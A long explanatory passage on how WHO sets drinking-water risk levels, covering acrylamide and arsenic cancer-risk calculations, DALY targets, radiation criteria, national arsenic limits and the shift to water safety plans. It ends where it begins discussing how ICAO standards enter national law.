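Here q₀ accounts for tumours that would appear without the chemical, and the analyst estimates the other coefficients from the data. At very low doses the terms in d² and higher powers are negligible, so the extra risk is close to q₁ × d, a straight line through zero. To be cautious, the analyst replaces the best estimate of q₁ with its one-sided 95% upper confidence limit, usually written q₁*.

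A person of 60 kg who drinks 2 litres a day of water with concentration c takes in a dose of 2c/60 per kilogram. Setting the extra risk over 70 years at 10⁻⁵ gives

c = 10⁻⁵ × 60 / (2 × q₁*)

For acrylamide one can work backwards from the guideline value to the slope it implies:

d = 0.0005 × 2 / 60 = 0.0000167 mg per kilogram a day

q₁* = 10⁻⁵ / 0.0000167 = 0.6 per mg per kilogram a day

WHO rounds most guideline values to one significant figure, so the original slope may have been anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.67.

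On this line, an extra risk of 10% corresponds to about 0.17 mg per kilogram a day, 10,000 times the dose from water at the guideline value. In a group of 50 rats, a common size for such studies, 10% is five animals. Researchers could not reliably detect a much smaller increase, so at lower risks the line depends on the model alone.

The level of 10⁻⁵ enters the calculation only at the last step. Because the calculation treats risk as proportional to dose, a state that prefers another level can rescale the guideline value without new toxicological work. For acrylamide, 10⁻⁴ gives 5 µg per litre and 10⁻⁶ gives 0.05 µg. Waterworks may generally add up to 1 mg of polymer per litre, and if 0.05% of that is acrylamide, the water contains at most 0.5 µg per litre, which is the guideline value. WHO expects real concentrations to be two or three times lower. A state that chose 10⁻⁶ would therefore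 have to require purer polymer or smaller doses of it, and its laboratories would have to measure close to the detection limit of 0.032 µg per litre. At 10⁻⁴ the rule would seldom matter, since tap water rarely contains more than a few micrograms per litre.

When laboratories cannot measure the concentration that corresponds to a 10⁻⁵ risk, or waterworks cannot achieve it, WHO sets a provisional guideline value at a practical concentration, so the risk is above 10⁻⁵.

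The calculation also covers only the added risk from the water. People take in far more acrylamide from bread and fried or roasted food than from water, and none of that counts towards the 10⁻⁵. A tolerable daily intake, by contrast, has to cover all sources.

### How far off could the estimate be?

If a city of a million people drank water at the guideline value for 70 years, a risk of 10⁻⁵ would mean ten extra cancers, or one every seven years. WHO presents this as a maximum and expects the true figure to be lower.

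The "maximum" is uncertain because the 95% confidence limit allows only for chance in the animal experiment. The calculation also assumes that the model has the right shape and that a rat's response can be converted into a person's. The conversion alone can change the result considerably, because toxicologists may compare doses by body weight or by body surface area, and small animals have more surface for their weight. For a 350 g rat and a 60 kg person, comparing by surface area makes the person about 5.5 times as sensitive per kilogram, which would lower a guideline value calculated by weight by the same factor.

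The assumption about how much people drink matters less. In three large studies in temperate countries, average consumption was only 1.0 to 1.3 litres a day, although 12% of Canadian adults drank more than 2 litres. Canadian children aged three to five drank about twice as much per kilogram as adults, but only for a few years of a 70-year lifetime.

WHO's *Drinking-Water Quality and Health-Related Risks* (1987) lists further weaknesses, including that laboratory rats are inbred and much more alike than people are. It also gives the best argument for using animals at all, which is that nearly every chemical known to cause cancer in people also causes it in other animals. That supports using animals to identify carcinogens, but we can infer little from it about the slope at doses 10,000 times lower.

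An increase in risk of 10⁻⁵ is too small to detect in practice by observing people. Detecting it would take about 29 billion exposed people and as many unexposed people, according to the formula used to compare such groups in radiation studies. Most experts agree that methods of estimating such small risks yield at best a range and not a precise number, according to *Drinking Water and Health*, a series of scientific reviews by the US National Academies. The slope for acrylamide is therefore more uncertain than the single figure of 0.5 µg per litre suggests. The figure is still useful to a regulator who wants to apply the same degree of caution to many chemicals.

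### Why one in 100,000?

WHO had issued drinking-water standards since 1958, but it first based values on estimated cancer risk in its 1984 guidelines. It could not set a target of zero because waterworks could not remove every trace of a carcinogen. WHO was also concerned that overly strict standards could leave some people without enough water. It therefore needed a level of risk above zero and a way to calculate the matching concentration.

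The method for calculating this risk came from the United States. By 1977 American scientists were applying the no-threshold assumption from radiation protection to carcinogens in drinking-water, as the National Academies describe. WHO adopted the multistage model used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and set values with it for seven organic chemicals, plus tentative values for three more.

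The level of 10⁻⁵ may also have come from the EPA. *Options for Updating the 2006 WHO Guidelines*, by Mara, Hamilton and colleagues, describes it as a lifetime cancer risk from water that the EPA accepted. But WHO seems to have left no documented reason for its choice. The specialists who reviewed the 1984 guidelines found only a statement that the level was arbitrary, and little to justify the choice of model or confidence limit. The best explanation may be that WHO needed a small round number and American regulators were already using this one.

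Those specialists, 15 people from nine countries, met at Medmenham in England in May 1987. They kept 10⁻⁵ but wanted WHO to say more explicitly that it was arbitrary, for instance by labelling it a "default" assumption. They also recommended replacing "acceptable risk" with "reference risk", to avoid political and semantic arguments. They reasoned that WHO could not justify one level of risk for the whole world, so each government should take responsibility for accepting the default or departing from it.

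This is a good defence of an arbitrary number, provided governments do reconsider it. The same report noted that some countries had taken WHO's values literally, without considering local conditions. In those countries, perhaps nobody ever decided that 10⁻⁵ was the right level, because WHO had offered it as a starting point and the government had adopted it as expert advice.

WHO still used 10⁻⁵ in its 2022 edition, where it calls such levels "hypothetical" risks. According to PHCPPros' *WHO unveils third addendum to guidelines for drinking water quality*, it has begun work on a fifth edition, with new reviews of disinfection by-products and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

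### Cancer and diarrhoea on one scale

The probability of illness is a poor measure for comparing cancer with diarrhoea, the main illness caused by germs in water. For the third edition of its guidelines, WHO therefore turned to a measure of lost health, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). *Quantifying public health risk in the WHO Guidelines for Drinking Water Quality* (Havelaar and Melse, 2003), a report for WHO and the Dutch environment ministry, sets out this measure. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The measure combines years lost through early death with years lived with illness, weighted by severity.

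WHO's target is a loss of no more than 10⁻⁶ DALYs per person per year. This is about 32 seconds of healthy life a year, or 37 minutes over 70 years. According to Mara and colleagues, the rationale was that it roughly matches the cancer level. A lifetime risk of 10⁻⁵ is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, so the two are equal if a case of cancer costs seven healthy years:

1.4 × 10⁻⁷ × 7 = 10⁻⁶

If that account is right, the arbitrary cancer level also influenced how thoroughly waterworks should remove germs. But WHO's guideline values for chemicals do not always reflect the DALY target, because many of them are derived from a dose at which no harm was observed.

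For a mild illness the target is extremely strict. A case of norovirus, a common stomach infection, costs about 9 × 10⁻⁴ DALYs, or eight hours of healthy life. The permitted rate is

10⁻⁶ / (9 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.0011 cases per person per year,

which is one case per person every 900 years. In a town of 100,000 people it would mean about 110 cases a year from drinking-water.

Health authorities could not find those cases. *Evolution of regulatory targets for drinking water quality* (Sinclair, O'Toole and colleagues, 2015) reports that people in rich countries have between 0.1 and 3.5 episodes of gastroenteritis a year, so the town would have at least 10,000 cases a year from all causes. In a British study, national surveillance recorded one identified infection for every 147 cases in the community. At that ratio, surveillance would record about one of the 110 cases, and nothing would show that the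 infection came from the water.

#### Is the target too strict?

Mara and colleagues think the target is too strict, at least for farms that irrigate crops with wastewater, to which WHO extended it in 2006. They propose 10⁻⁴ DALYs per person per year, a hundred times higher. In 2001 people in low- and middle-income countries lost an average of 0.0119 DALYs each to diarrhoea, and the proposed target would raise that to 0.0120, an increase of less than 1%. The equivalent cancer risk would be about 10⁻³ over a lifetime, or roughly 10⁻⁵ a year, compared with the 4.6 × 10⁻³ a year at which Americans develop cancer of any kind.

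These comparisons have the same weakness as ICRP's argument from natural background radiation. Where diarrhoea is very common, almost any additional source looks small, but several sources that each add 1% soon add up to a noticeable increase. Mara and colleagues also describe the tolerated risk as one extra episode of diarrhoea per person every 100 years, but by their own figures for norovirus it is one every nine years.

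Their practical argument is better. The looser target would let a hundred times as many germs remain, so a poor city could treat its wastewater in simple ponds, or have market traders wash the vegetables, and spend the savings on toilets and clean water that would prevent more illness. WHO had already partly accepted this in its 2006 guidelines, which let countries with a lot of diarrhoea start with a national target of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴ DALYs if other measures were more cost-effective. The disagreement is therefore about the default target, which matters because some governments adopt defaults without much thought.

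### Why does WHO allow more risk from radioactivity?

WHO has a separate criterion for radioactivity in drinking-water, a dose of 0.1 mSv from a year's consumption. With ICRP's coefficient of 5.7% total harm per sievert for the whole population, 70 years at that dose carry a risk of

0.0001 Sv × 70 × 0.057 = 4 × 10⁻⁴,

The risk at the radiation criterion is 40 times the level for a chemical, or 35 times with the rounder coefficient of 5%. Either way, the risk is well above 10⁻⁴, the highest level that WHO suggests to states for chemicals. To match 10⁻⁵, the criterion would have to be 0.0025 mSv a year.

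The true gap is probably wider than the calculation suggests, because the figure for chemicals is an upper bound and ICRP's is not. The way scientists estimate the two risks therefore does not explain the gap.

Part of the gap arises because the dose criterion covers all radioactive substances in the water together, while each chemical has its own allowance. WHO asks regulators to assess chemicals together only in certain cases, such as the trihalomethanes, a family of chlorination by-products. Regulators divide the concentration of each trihalomethane by its guideline value, and the sum of these ratios should not exceed 1.

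Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what regulators compare the risk with. A dose of 0.1 mSv is a tenth of the natural background without radon, and much of the radioactivity in water comes from rocks. A criterion of 0.0025 mSv would be a 400th of that background, and many unpolluted wells would probably fail it. Acrylamide, by contrast, gets into water from polymer that waterworks add, and they can limit it by buying purer polymer.

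This is a difference in the cost of avoiding the risk, and it doesn't affect how harmful the resulting cancer is. Arsenic, a carcinogen that also comes largely from rocks, fits the same pattern. A table from the second edition of WHO's guidelines, reproduced by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives a skin cancer risk of 6 × 10⁻⁴ at the guideline value.

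## Why do WHO and many countries accept more risk from arsenic?

Most natural waters contain less than 1 to 2 µg of arsenic per litre, but in some places rocks release enough to make the concentration in groundwater thousands of times higher. If WHO applied its usual cancer risk level of 10⁻⁵ to arsenic, even ordinary natural water would often exceed the limit. WHO instead recommends a provisional value of 10 µg/l, at which most estimates put the cancer risk at more than 100 times that usual level.

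### From 200 µg/l to a provisional 10

WHO's first standard for arsenic, in 1958, was 200 µg/l. WHO cut this to 50 µg/l in 1963 as evidence of harm accumulated, according to *Arsenic in drinking water* (Frisbie and Mitchell, 2022). In 1971 it called 50 µg/l a "tentative limit". It saw no real proof yet that arsenic in water caused cancer, but advised keeping the level as low as possible. Ordinary laboratories could not reliably measure much less than 50 µg/l.

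By 1993 WHO accepted that arsenic caused skin cancer. It calculated a health-based value of 0.17 µg/l but set the provisional guideline value at 10 µg/l, which it considered the lowest concentration that laboratories could routinely measure. Later editions of the guidelines added cancers of the lung, bladder and kidney to the known effects but did not change the guideline value. In 2011 WHO also justified the value by the difficulty of removing arsenic from water.

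WHO's 2022 edition still gives both reasons, but the one about measurement has become weak. WHO puts the lowest concentration that laboratories can reliably quantify at between 1 and 10 µg/l, and lists an instrument that can detect 0.1 µg/l. That instrument is expensive, but Frisbie and Mitchell describe cheaper chemical tests with detection limits of 0.3 to 7.5 µg/l. Some of these tests need extra steps to remove interference from other substances, and laboratories can usually detect arsenic at concentrations too low to measure accurately.

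The better reason is that arsenic is harder to remove below 10 µg/l. An ordinary waterworks should be able to reach that level by coagulation, in which operators add a chemical that makes particles clump together. WHO considers 5 µg/l or less technically feasible, but only with careful control of the process, which a city utility can manage more easily than a village.

### How large is the risk at 10 µg/l?

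Scientists have data on people in Taiwan, Chile and Argentina who drank arsenic-contaminated water for years, whereas for acrylamide WHO had to extrapolate from rats. The main estimates of arsenic's cancer risk still differ by a factor of more than ten, partly because they count different cancers.

The most influential American estimate came from the National Research Council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001), which put the added lifetime risk of bladder or lung cancer at about 1 in 1,000 for water with only 3 µg/l. At 10 µg/l the risk was more than 3 in 1,000, according to EHS Today's *Study Shows Bigger Risk From Arsenic in Drinking Water*. The Council also calculated a lower figure of just over 1 in 1,000, reported in WaterWorld's *National Academies study confirms cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water*. The figures differ because the method scales arsenic's effect to the rate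 at which people get these cancers anyway, which is lower in Taiwan than in the United States.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its own reassessment in 2003 and finished it in 2025. EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Inorganic Arsenic* (2025) combines many studies, including some of people whose water contained less than 100 µg/l. For 10,000 people who drink water at 10 µg/l all their lives, EPA estimates 7.9 extra cases of bladder cancer and 10.1 of lung cancer, or 1.8 per 1,000 in total. The older figure in EPA's *Arsenic, Inorganic* (1995) works out at 0.5 per 1,000.

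Health Canada's *Draft Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality, Arsenic* (2025) gives a higher estimate, 7 per 1,000 for lung cancer alone. The table compares these results with the 1 in 100,000 that WHO normally allows.

| Estimate | Harm counted | Extra lifetime risk at 10 µg/l, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, 1993 | Skin cancer | About 60 |
| EPA, 1995 | Skin cancer | 50 |
| National Research Council, 2001, Taiwanese background rate | Bladder and lung cancer | More than 100 |
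| National Research Council, 2001, American background rate | Bladder and lung cancer | More than 300 |
| California, as Frisbie and Mitchell apply its formula | Deaths from bladder and lung cancer | 250 |
| EPA, 2025 | Bladder and lung cancer | 180 |
| Health Canada, 2025 | Lung cancer | 700 |

Most of these are central estimates, whereas WHO's 10⁻⁵ is an upper bound. For a like-for-like comparison one can take EPA's upper-bound slope for the two cancers together, 0.0317 per µg per kilogram of body weight a day, and WHO's usual adult of 60 kg who drinks 2 litres a day:

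d = 10⁻⁵ / 0.0317 = 0.000315 µg per kilogram a day

c = 0.000315 × 60 / 2 = 0.0095 µg per litre

By this calculation, the usual risk level would require a guideline value about a thousandth of 10 µg/l, which is a tenth of the lowest concentration that the most sensitive instrument listed by WHO can detect.

Cancer may not be the main harm from arsenic. For the same 10,000 people, EPA estimates 110 extra cases of heart disease and 129 of diabetes, each at least six times the number of cancers.

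All these figures depend on the risk at low concentrations, which WHO considers highly uncertain. It finds no biological basis for choosing between a linear and a nonlinear relationship between dose and risk. Some toxicologists argue for a threshold, which could make the cancer risk at 10 µg/l very small. The National Research Council thought the extra cancers would be hard to detect in American populations, so studies of people are unlikely to settle the question soon. Even so, the evidence for arsenic is much stronger than for most chemicals with a guideline value, because it comes from people and covers concentrations within ten times the guideline value. Even if EPA's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be 18 times WHO's usual level.

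### What do countries allow?

Frisbie and Mitchell looked for the arsenic rules of 195 countries and found them for 176. In 136 countries the limit was 10 µg/l or lower, and in 40 it was higher, usually 50. These 40 countries had 32% of the world's population. Their average yearly income per person was about $5,400, compared with $17,700 in the countries that met WHO's value.

China makes up more than half of that 32%, and its entry is misleading. The survey lists it at 50 µg/l under a 2006 standard that set 10 µg/l for larger supplies and allowed 50 µg/l only for small rural ones. A revision in force since April 2023 removed that exception. Without China, which has about 18% of the world's people, the share falls to roughly 14%.

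India, which has nearly as many people as China, skews the count the other way. The survey lists its limit as 10 µg/l, but Indian rules allow 50 µg/l where there is no other source. Counting India as above WHO's value and China as meeting it brings the figure back to about 32%. Other entries may also be out of date, since the average rule in the survey dated from 2011.

A country's limit is also a poor guide to how much arsenic people drink. Chad, Mali and Burundi have the same 10 µg/l limit as Germany and Japan, but a government can adopt WHO's number without having the laboratories to test every well. Low-income countries had stricter limits on average (21 µg/l) than upper-middle-income ones (38 µg/l), though the difference could be due to chance, and a probable misprint in Paraguay's decree raises the upper-middle-income average.

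Few countries set a limit below 10 µg/l. Denmark's is 5 µg/l and Sudan's is 7 µg/l. Grenada's limit of 1 µg/l is probably another misprint, since its decree otherwise copies WHO's values.

In 1999 the National Academies found that the US limit for arsenic in drinking water, then 50 µg/l, did not protect the public well enough. After comparing costs and benefits, EPA proposed a limit of 5 µg/l, but raised it to 10 after public comment, against the advice of its own scientific advisers. In March 2001 EPA put the rule on hold and asked the National Research Council to check the risk. The Council's risk estimates were higher than EPA's, but EPA kept the limit at 10 µg/l. Its non-binding health goal for arsenic is zero.

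Canada has proposed lowering its arsenic limit from 10 to 5 µg/l. Health Canada expects this to halve the added lung cancer risk, from 7 to 3.5 per 1,000, which is still 350 times 10⁻⁵. It chose 5 µg/l because treatment, including household devices, can achieve that level, and it asks suppliers to follow ALARA even below the limit, as in radiation protection. Many water systems would need new equipment, and Health Canada expects the cost to burden small communities most. In June 2026 the final guideline was still among the work planned for 2026–2027, according to Canadian Water Network's *What’s new in Canada’s drinking water quality guidelines?* (2026).

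### Bangladesh and the 50 µg/l limit

From the 1970s, millions of families in Bangladesh switched from ponds and rivers to shallow wells, largely to avoid diarrhoeal disease. In the 1990s it became clear that many of the wells contained arsenic. A national survey in 2009 found that about 20 million people drank water with more than 50 µg/l of arsenic, and about 45 million drank water with more than 10 µg/l.

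Bangladesh has kept WHO's former value of 50 µg/l for arsenic, probably for practical reasons. A limit of 10 µg/l would more than double the number of people whose water officially fails, without giving any of them a better source. Cheap field tests are also less reliable near 10 µg/l, so more wells would need a laboratory test.

California's formula, about 0.00025 cancer deaths per person for each µg/l, gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose that the 20 million people above 50 µg/l drink water with 150 on average, and the 25 million between 10 and 50 drink water with 25. Enforcing the existing limit would then avoid

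20 million × (150 − 50) × 0.00025 = 500,000 cancer deaths

over a lifetime, or about 7,000 a year. Bringing everyone down to 10 µg/l would avoid nearly 300,000 more, but the government would have to find better water for 45 million people instead of 20 million. These averages are invented, but as long as the worst wells are far above 50, the government can prevent most deaths per person reached by starting there.

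The cleaner source may carry germs. Scharp, Sargsyan and colleagues (2018), in *Arsenic Primer*, a guide from UNICEF and WHO, warn of "risk substitution", in which a remedy for arsenic exposes people to more microbes. A person who switches from water at 50 µg/l to water at 10 avoids a risk of about 1% of dying of cancer. If each death costs 15 years of healthy life, the gain is

0.01 × 15 / 70 = 0.002 DALYs a year.

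At the 2001 average of 0.0119 DALYs lost to diarrhoea in poorer countries, an increase of about 18% in the disease would cancel the gain. The real break-even point is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out heart disease and diarrhoea kills fewer people now than in 2001. But going back to an untreated pond could easily cause that large an increase. The harm would also come at once and mostly affect small children, while arsenic takes years or decades to cause cancer.

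This argument applies only when the alternative to a well is dirty water. Arsenic levels can differ greatly between wells, so some families can switch to a neighbour's well or a deeper one without drinking more germs. A family that moves from a well with 150 µg/l to a good deep well may end up below 10 µg/l whatever the legal limit is. The limit matters more for wells between 10 and 50 µg/l, because official testers may tell their owners that the water is safe.

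### Compromise or false reassurance?

Supporters of the provisional value can point out that a guideline value of 0.01 µg/l would be useless, because no country could meet it or even check whether it had. Conventional treatment can achieve 10 µg/l, which gives a country at 50 µg/l a realistic next step. WHO states openly that it based the value on practical limits. Its guidelines do not bind states, so a rich country can set a lower limit and a poor one can take longer to reach 10 µg/l.

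Frisbie and Mitchell think WHO's value of 10 µg/l is out of date and that countries mistake it for a safe level. They argue that both rich and poor countries could now adopt stricter limits, because measurement and treatment have improved and some people can switch to other water sources. Governments that copy the value into law also tend to leave out WHO's explanation, including that the value is provisional. Scharp and colleagues, including two co-authors who worked at WHO, list the belief that national standards are safe among the common myths about arsenic.

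The criticism is strongest for rich countries. Denmark's limit and Canada's proposal show that both governments consider 5 µg/l workable, and arsenic can now be measured reliably at that level. The criticism is weaker for Bangladesh, where a lower limit would achieve little until more people have water that meets the present one. WHO could meet much of the criticism without changing its guideline value by publishing the estimated risk beside it. A government adopting 10 µg/l would then know that it was accepting something like 2 extra cancers per 1,000 people.

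The 2026 edition probably left the arsenic value unchanged, because WHO does not mention arsenic among the key updates, which do include references to further guidance on lead. The announcement carried by Water Online focused on basic supply, reporting that 2.1 billion people still lack safely managed drinking water and that 106 million of them drink directly from rivers, lakes and other surface water.

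New evidence may prompt a review of the limits on arsenic. In October 2025 a joint committee of FAO and WHO reassessed arsenic in the diet (WHO's *Evaluation of certain contaminants in food*). *EFSA evaluation of glycerol*, a news digest from the toxicology consultancy bibra, reports that the committee based its assessment on heart disease and took 0.3 µg per kilogram of body weight a day as its reference point. Water at the guideline value would by itself give WHO's standard adult slightly more than that, 0.33 µg per kilogram a day. The committee found that total intake could be at least 2.5 times the reference point even where water contained less than 10 µg/l, because rice and other foods also contain arsenic. A stricter guideline value would therefore remove only part of the excess.

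## Why did drinking-water regulation move from testing to safety plans?

Laboratory tests work fairly well for a slow poison such as arsenic, whose concentration in a well also tends to change slowly. They work less well for germs. WHO notes that germ numbers in water often vary rapidly, that a short peak can start an outbreak, and that many people may have drunk the water by the time anyone detects the contamination. A laboratory typically needs about a day just to grow the bacteria from a sample.

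For this reason, WHO has recommended since 2004 that suppliers rely on a water safety plan, which documents how they assess and control hazards from the water source to the consumer. Suppliers still test the finished water, but mainly to confirm that the controls are working.

### What a sample can miss

Laboratories seldom test routinely for the germs that make people ill, because there are too many kinds. They test instead for indicator bacteria such as *E. coli*, which live in the gut and are a sign that faeces have reached the water. The European Union allows no *E. coli* in a 100-millilitre sample.

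*Measuring the Impacts of Water Safety Plans in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Kumpel, Delaire and colleagues, 2018) covered 99 water systems. The median system served 7,140 people, and the median number of microbial tests after plans were in place was 12 a year. At 100 litres per person a day, a supplier with those median figures would deliver about 260 million litres a year and test 1.2 litres of it.

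Suppose that heavy rain contaminates this supply for three days, leaving one *E. coli* bacterium per litre. A monthly test has about a 10% chance of falling within those days. Even then, a 100-millilitre sample contains only 0.1 bacteria on average, so the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5%

The overall chance of detection is therefore just under 1%, although a person who drinks 2 litres a day would swallow about six of the bacteria over the three days. Daily testing would raise the chance to 26%. With heavier contamination, almost any sample taken during those days would be positive, but a monthly test would still miss the event nine times out of ten.

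### Milwaukee, 1993

In the spring of 1993 the parasite *Cryptosporidium* got through one of the two water treatment plants serving Milwaukee, Wisconsin. Investigators estimated from telephone surveys that 403,000 people had diarrhoea, about a quarter of the area's population. More than 50 people died, most of whom had AIDS.

Samples of treated water from both plants contained no coliforms, the group of indicator bacteria that includes *E. coli*, and the water met the standards then in force. The results were correct, but chlorine kills coliforms easily and has little effect on *Cryptosporidium*, so even more frequent tests of the same kind would not have revealed the contamination.

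The treated water was unusually cloudy from about 23 March, with peaks of 1.7 turbidity units on 28 and 30 March, a sign that the filters were letting particles through. The readings were within the legal limits, so the rules did not oblige anyone to stop the plant. The health department began to investigate on 5 April because so many people were missing work and school. The city did not tell residents to boil their water until the evening of 7 April, and it closed the plant two days later.

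*New Perspectives in Monitoring Drinking Water Microbial Quality* (Figueras and Borrego, 2010) attributes such outbreaks to relatively common failures, typically heavy rain followed by inadequate disinfection. A supplier can therefore foresee many of these failures and decide in advance what to do.

### How a plan works

The food industry had already dealt with a similar problem. In the 1960s the American company Pillsbury was making food for astronauts, and testing enough of each batch to be sure it was safe would have used up much of the food. Pillsbury and its partners instead identified the steps at which food could become unsafe and controlled them. This method, called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), spread through the food industry. Water suppliers adapted it and combined it with their older practice of placing several barriers between germs and the consumer, such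 as a protected source, a filter and chlorine.

A supplier first assembles a team, which maps the system from the land around the source to the tap. The team then lists what could go wrong at each point and ranks the hazards, often by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. For each serious hazard it chooses a control, a measurement that shows whether the control is working, and a correction for when it is not. An invented town that takes its water from a river might produce this:

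| Hazard | Score | Control | Measurement and limit | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain washes cattle dung into the river | 4 × 5 = 20 | Filters | Turbidity after each filter, at most 1 unit | Divert the water to waste and supply the town from storage |
| Pressure drops and a main draws in sewage | 3 × 4 = 12 | Standby pumps | Pressure in the mains, above a set minimum | Flush the main and tell residents to boil water |
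| The chlorine pump fails | 2 × 5 = 10 | A second pump | Free chlorine, at least 0.2 mg per litre | Switch pumps and hold back the water |

Sensors can take all three measurements continuously, so operators learn of a problem within minutes instead of a day. Many plans have two limits for each measurement. When a reading passes the operational limit, staff adjust the process, and when it passes the critical limit, they can no longer be confident that the water is safe. One plan in north-eastern Spain set its turbidity limits after the sand filters at 0.75 and 1 unit, according to Setty, Kayser and colleagues in *Water quality, compliance, and health outcomes among utilities implementing Water Safety Plans*. Under that plan, Milwaukee's peak of 1.7 units would have required urgent action.

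The last steps check the plan itself. The supplier tests finished water for *E. coli*, follows up complaints, and revises the plan periodically and after any incident. A separate public agency audits the supplier. WHO wants the agency to be independent of the supplier because a supplier that supervises itself has a conflict of interest. WHO regards penalties as a last resort.

### What happened to the numeric target?

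The target now determines how much the controls have to achieve. In an example in the guidelines, WHO assumes that river water contains 10 rotaviruses, a common cause of diarrhoea in children, per litre. To meet the target of 10⁻⁶ DALYs per person per year, the finished water may contain no more than one in 32,000 litres. Treatment must therefore reduce the number of viruses by a factor of

10 × 32,000 = 320,000, or about 10^5.5

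Engineers call this a 5.5-log reduction and can divide it among several barriers, because the barriers' log reductions add up. If the filters remove 99% of the viruses (2 logs), chlorine has to inactivate 99.97% of the rest (3.5 logs). The plant then needs operating limits that keep each barrier performing at that level.

Nobody could confirm the result by testing tap water, because finding a single virus might require examining 32,000 litres. Aviation planners handled the same difficulty by setting limits on altimeter errors, which they could measure.

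This approach depends on estimates of how well a barrier works at a given turbidity or chlorine level, which engineers establish in trials, and of how many germs are in the source water. If a storm raised the number of viruses from 10 to 1,000 per litre, the town would need a 7.5-log reduction. A plant designed for a 5.5-log reduction would miss the target by a factor of 100, even if every reading stayed within its limits.

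For chemicals, the guideline value can have the same role. With acrylamide, for example, the decisive check is when the waterworks buys its polymer.

### Do the plans work?

WHO's 2004 guidelines called water safety plans the "most effective means" of consistently ensuring safe water (quoted in Bartram (2009), *Water Safety Plan Manual*). By 2018, suppliers in at least 93 countries had introduced them. The evidence that they improve health is much weaker than WHO's endorsement and their wide adoption suggest.

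The most favourable results come from Iceland, which classed drinking-water as food in 1995 and so required waterworks to manage hazards as food companies do. Gunnarsdottir, Gardarsson and colleagues (2012), in *Benefits of Water Safety Plans*, found that high bacterial counts and breaches of the water rules became less frequent after utilities introduced plans. They also estimated that people in areas with a plan were 14% less likely to develop clinical diarrhoea.

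*Áhrif gæðakerfa vatnsveitna á lýðheilsu* (Gunnarsdóttir, Garðarsson and Sigmundsdóttir, 2014) gives the health data in more detail. At seven health centres, the average number of recorded cases fell by 31%, from 2.74 to 1.88 per 1,000 people a month. The 14% figure comes from the medians, which fell from 1.60 to 1.37. The worst months improved most, as one would expect if the plans prevented outbreaks. The rate exceeded in only 5% of months fell from 9.37 to 4.90.

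The study had no randomly chosen control group, and the three centres with the largest falls in diarrhoea had only 17 to 34 months of records from before the plan, so an unusually bad period early on could have exaggerated the effect. To check whether doctors had changed how they recorded illness, the researchers compared diarrhoea with pneumonia, which does not spread through water. The two did not rise and fall together at the three centres with suitable data, which included two of those with the largest falls.

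All 12 waterborne outbreaks recorded in Iceland from 1997 to 2010 were at small supplies without a safety plan. But larger utilities had generally adopted plans first, so supply size may explain part of the difference in outbreaks. Iceland is also unusual because about 95% of its drinking-water is untreated groundwater, so keeping contamination out matters more there than in a city that filters and chlorinates its water.

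Setty and colleagues looked for the same benefit in large French and Spanish systems that already treated their water thoroughly. They had health data for three locations:

- At the first French location, gastroenteritis rose by 7% after the plan, compared with 11% in a nearby area without one. This is a relative reduction of about 4%, but it was barely statistically significant and rested on a single year of earlier data.
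- At the second French location, there was no detectable effect.
- At the Spanish location, hospital cases among adults rose compared with the area without a plan, though the numbers were small.

Compliance with water quality limits improved at most of the five locations where the researchers examined it. Several of the researchers worked for Suez, whose network they studied, which makes the weak health results more credible.

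These results don't rule out a larger benefit, because plans are partly meant to prevent rare disasters. If a plan prevented one serious outbreak per utility every 50 years, a four-year study of three utilities would on average cover only about a quarter of a prevented outbreak. The argument for plans therefore rests more on the known failings of tests than on measured gains in health.

#### Plans on paper

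In the Asia-Pacific study, 82 of the 99 systems reported that their plans had led to better infrastructure, and the median number of microbial tests rose from three to 12 a year. The share of tests that met national standards did not change significantly, although many sites lacked data or had reported full compliance from the start. Kumpel and colleagues had no control group, so they could not tell how many of the improvements would have happened anyway. *Status of Water Safety Plan Development and Implementation in Uganda* describes a study in the Democratic Republic of Congo which found that plans improved people's understanding of the risks but not the microbiological quality of their water.

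Many of the Asia-Pacific suppliers could not afford the repairs that their plans called for. The plans also take staff time, even at a large company. Suez's utilities needed an average of 10.5 person-months to introduce one and four more each year to maintain it.

Bartram's manual warns against a plan that is filed away and never used. Auditors are supposed to catch this, but Kumpel and colleagues generally found no relationship between a system's audit score and its results. Most of the plans were only one to three years old, so the benefits may not have had time to appear. The auditors may also have given too much credit for good documents. A government that relies on audits should therefore keep testing the water independently.

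### Deadlines and small supplies

The European Union adopted a new drinking-water directive in December 2020 that requires this approach but keeps numeric limits and routine tests. Member states had until 12 January 2023 to put it into national law. They must complete the first risk assessments of the land around water sources by 12 July 2027, and suppliers must assess their own systems by 12 January 2029. Both must review their assessments at least every six years.

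Gunnarsdóttir reports in a later paper that *E. coli* had already become significantly less common in European drinking-water under the older 1998 directive, which relied on limits and tests. The same paper notes that many studies have found poorer water at small supplies, where information is also often lacking. Yet the new directive lets states exempt suppliers serving 50 to 500 people from assessing their systems, provided water quality does not suffer.

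Small supplies are also a main subject of WHO's June 2026 addendum. WHO keeps safety plans as its recommended method but now states more clearly that laws must explicitly provide for small supplies and that governments must support them. Untrained and sometimes unpaid villagers run many of these supplies and are unlikely to have turbidity sensors or an engineer to set limits.

The addendum therefore gives more guidance on sanitary inspections, in which someone visits the supply and looks for likely causes of contamination, usually with a checklist. The findings can be used in a safety plan, and WHO's *Sanitary inspection packages* accepts inspections as a simpler alternative to a plan in some settings. The addendum also includes new or updated tables for deciding what to fix first, which combine microbial test results with an assessment of how well the supplier manages risk. An official using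 both could give priority to a well with a cracked cover and a latrine beside it, even if its last sample was clean.

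## How do these numbers become national law, and who consented to them?

ICAO, ICRP and WHO cannot legislate for any country. Their numbers enter national law by three routes, and governments, parliaments and the public have more say in some than in others.

### Aviation: comply or notify a difference

ICAO comes closest to making law. Under Article 37 of the Chicago Convention, states undertake to keep their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts international standards for that purpose. Adopting a standard requires a two-thirds vote of the Council under Article 90, or 24 of its 36 members. ICAO then sends the text to all 193 member states. The standard takes effect after three months, or a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of the states register disapproval.

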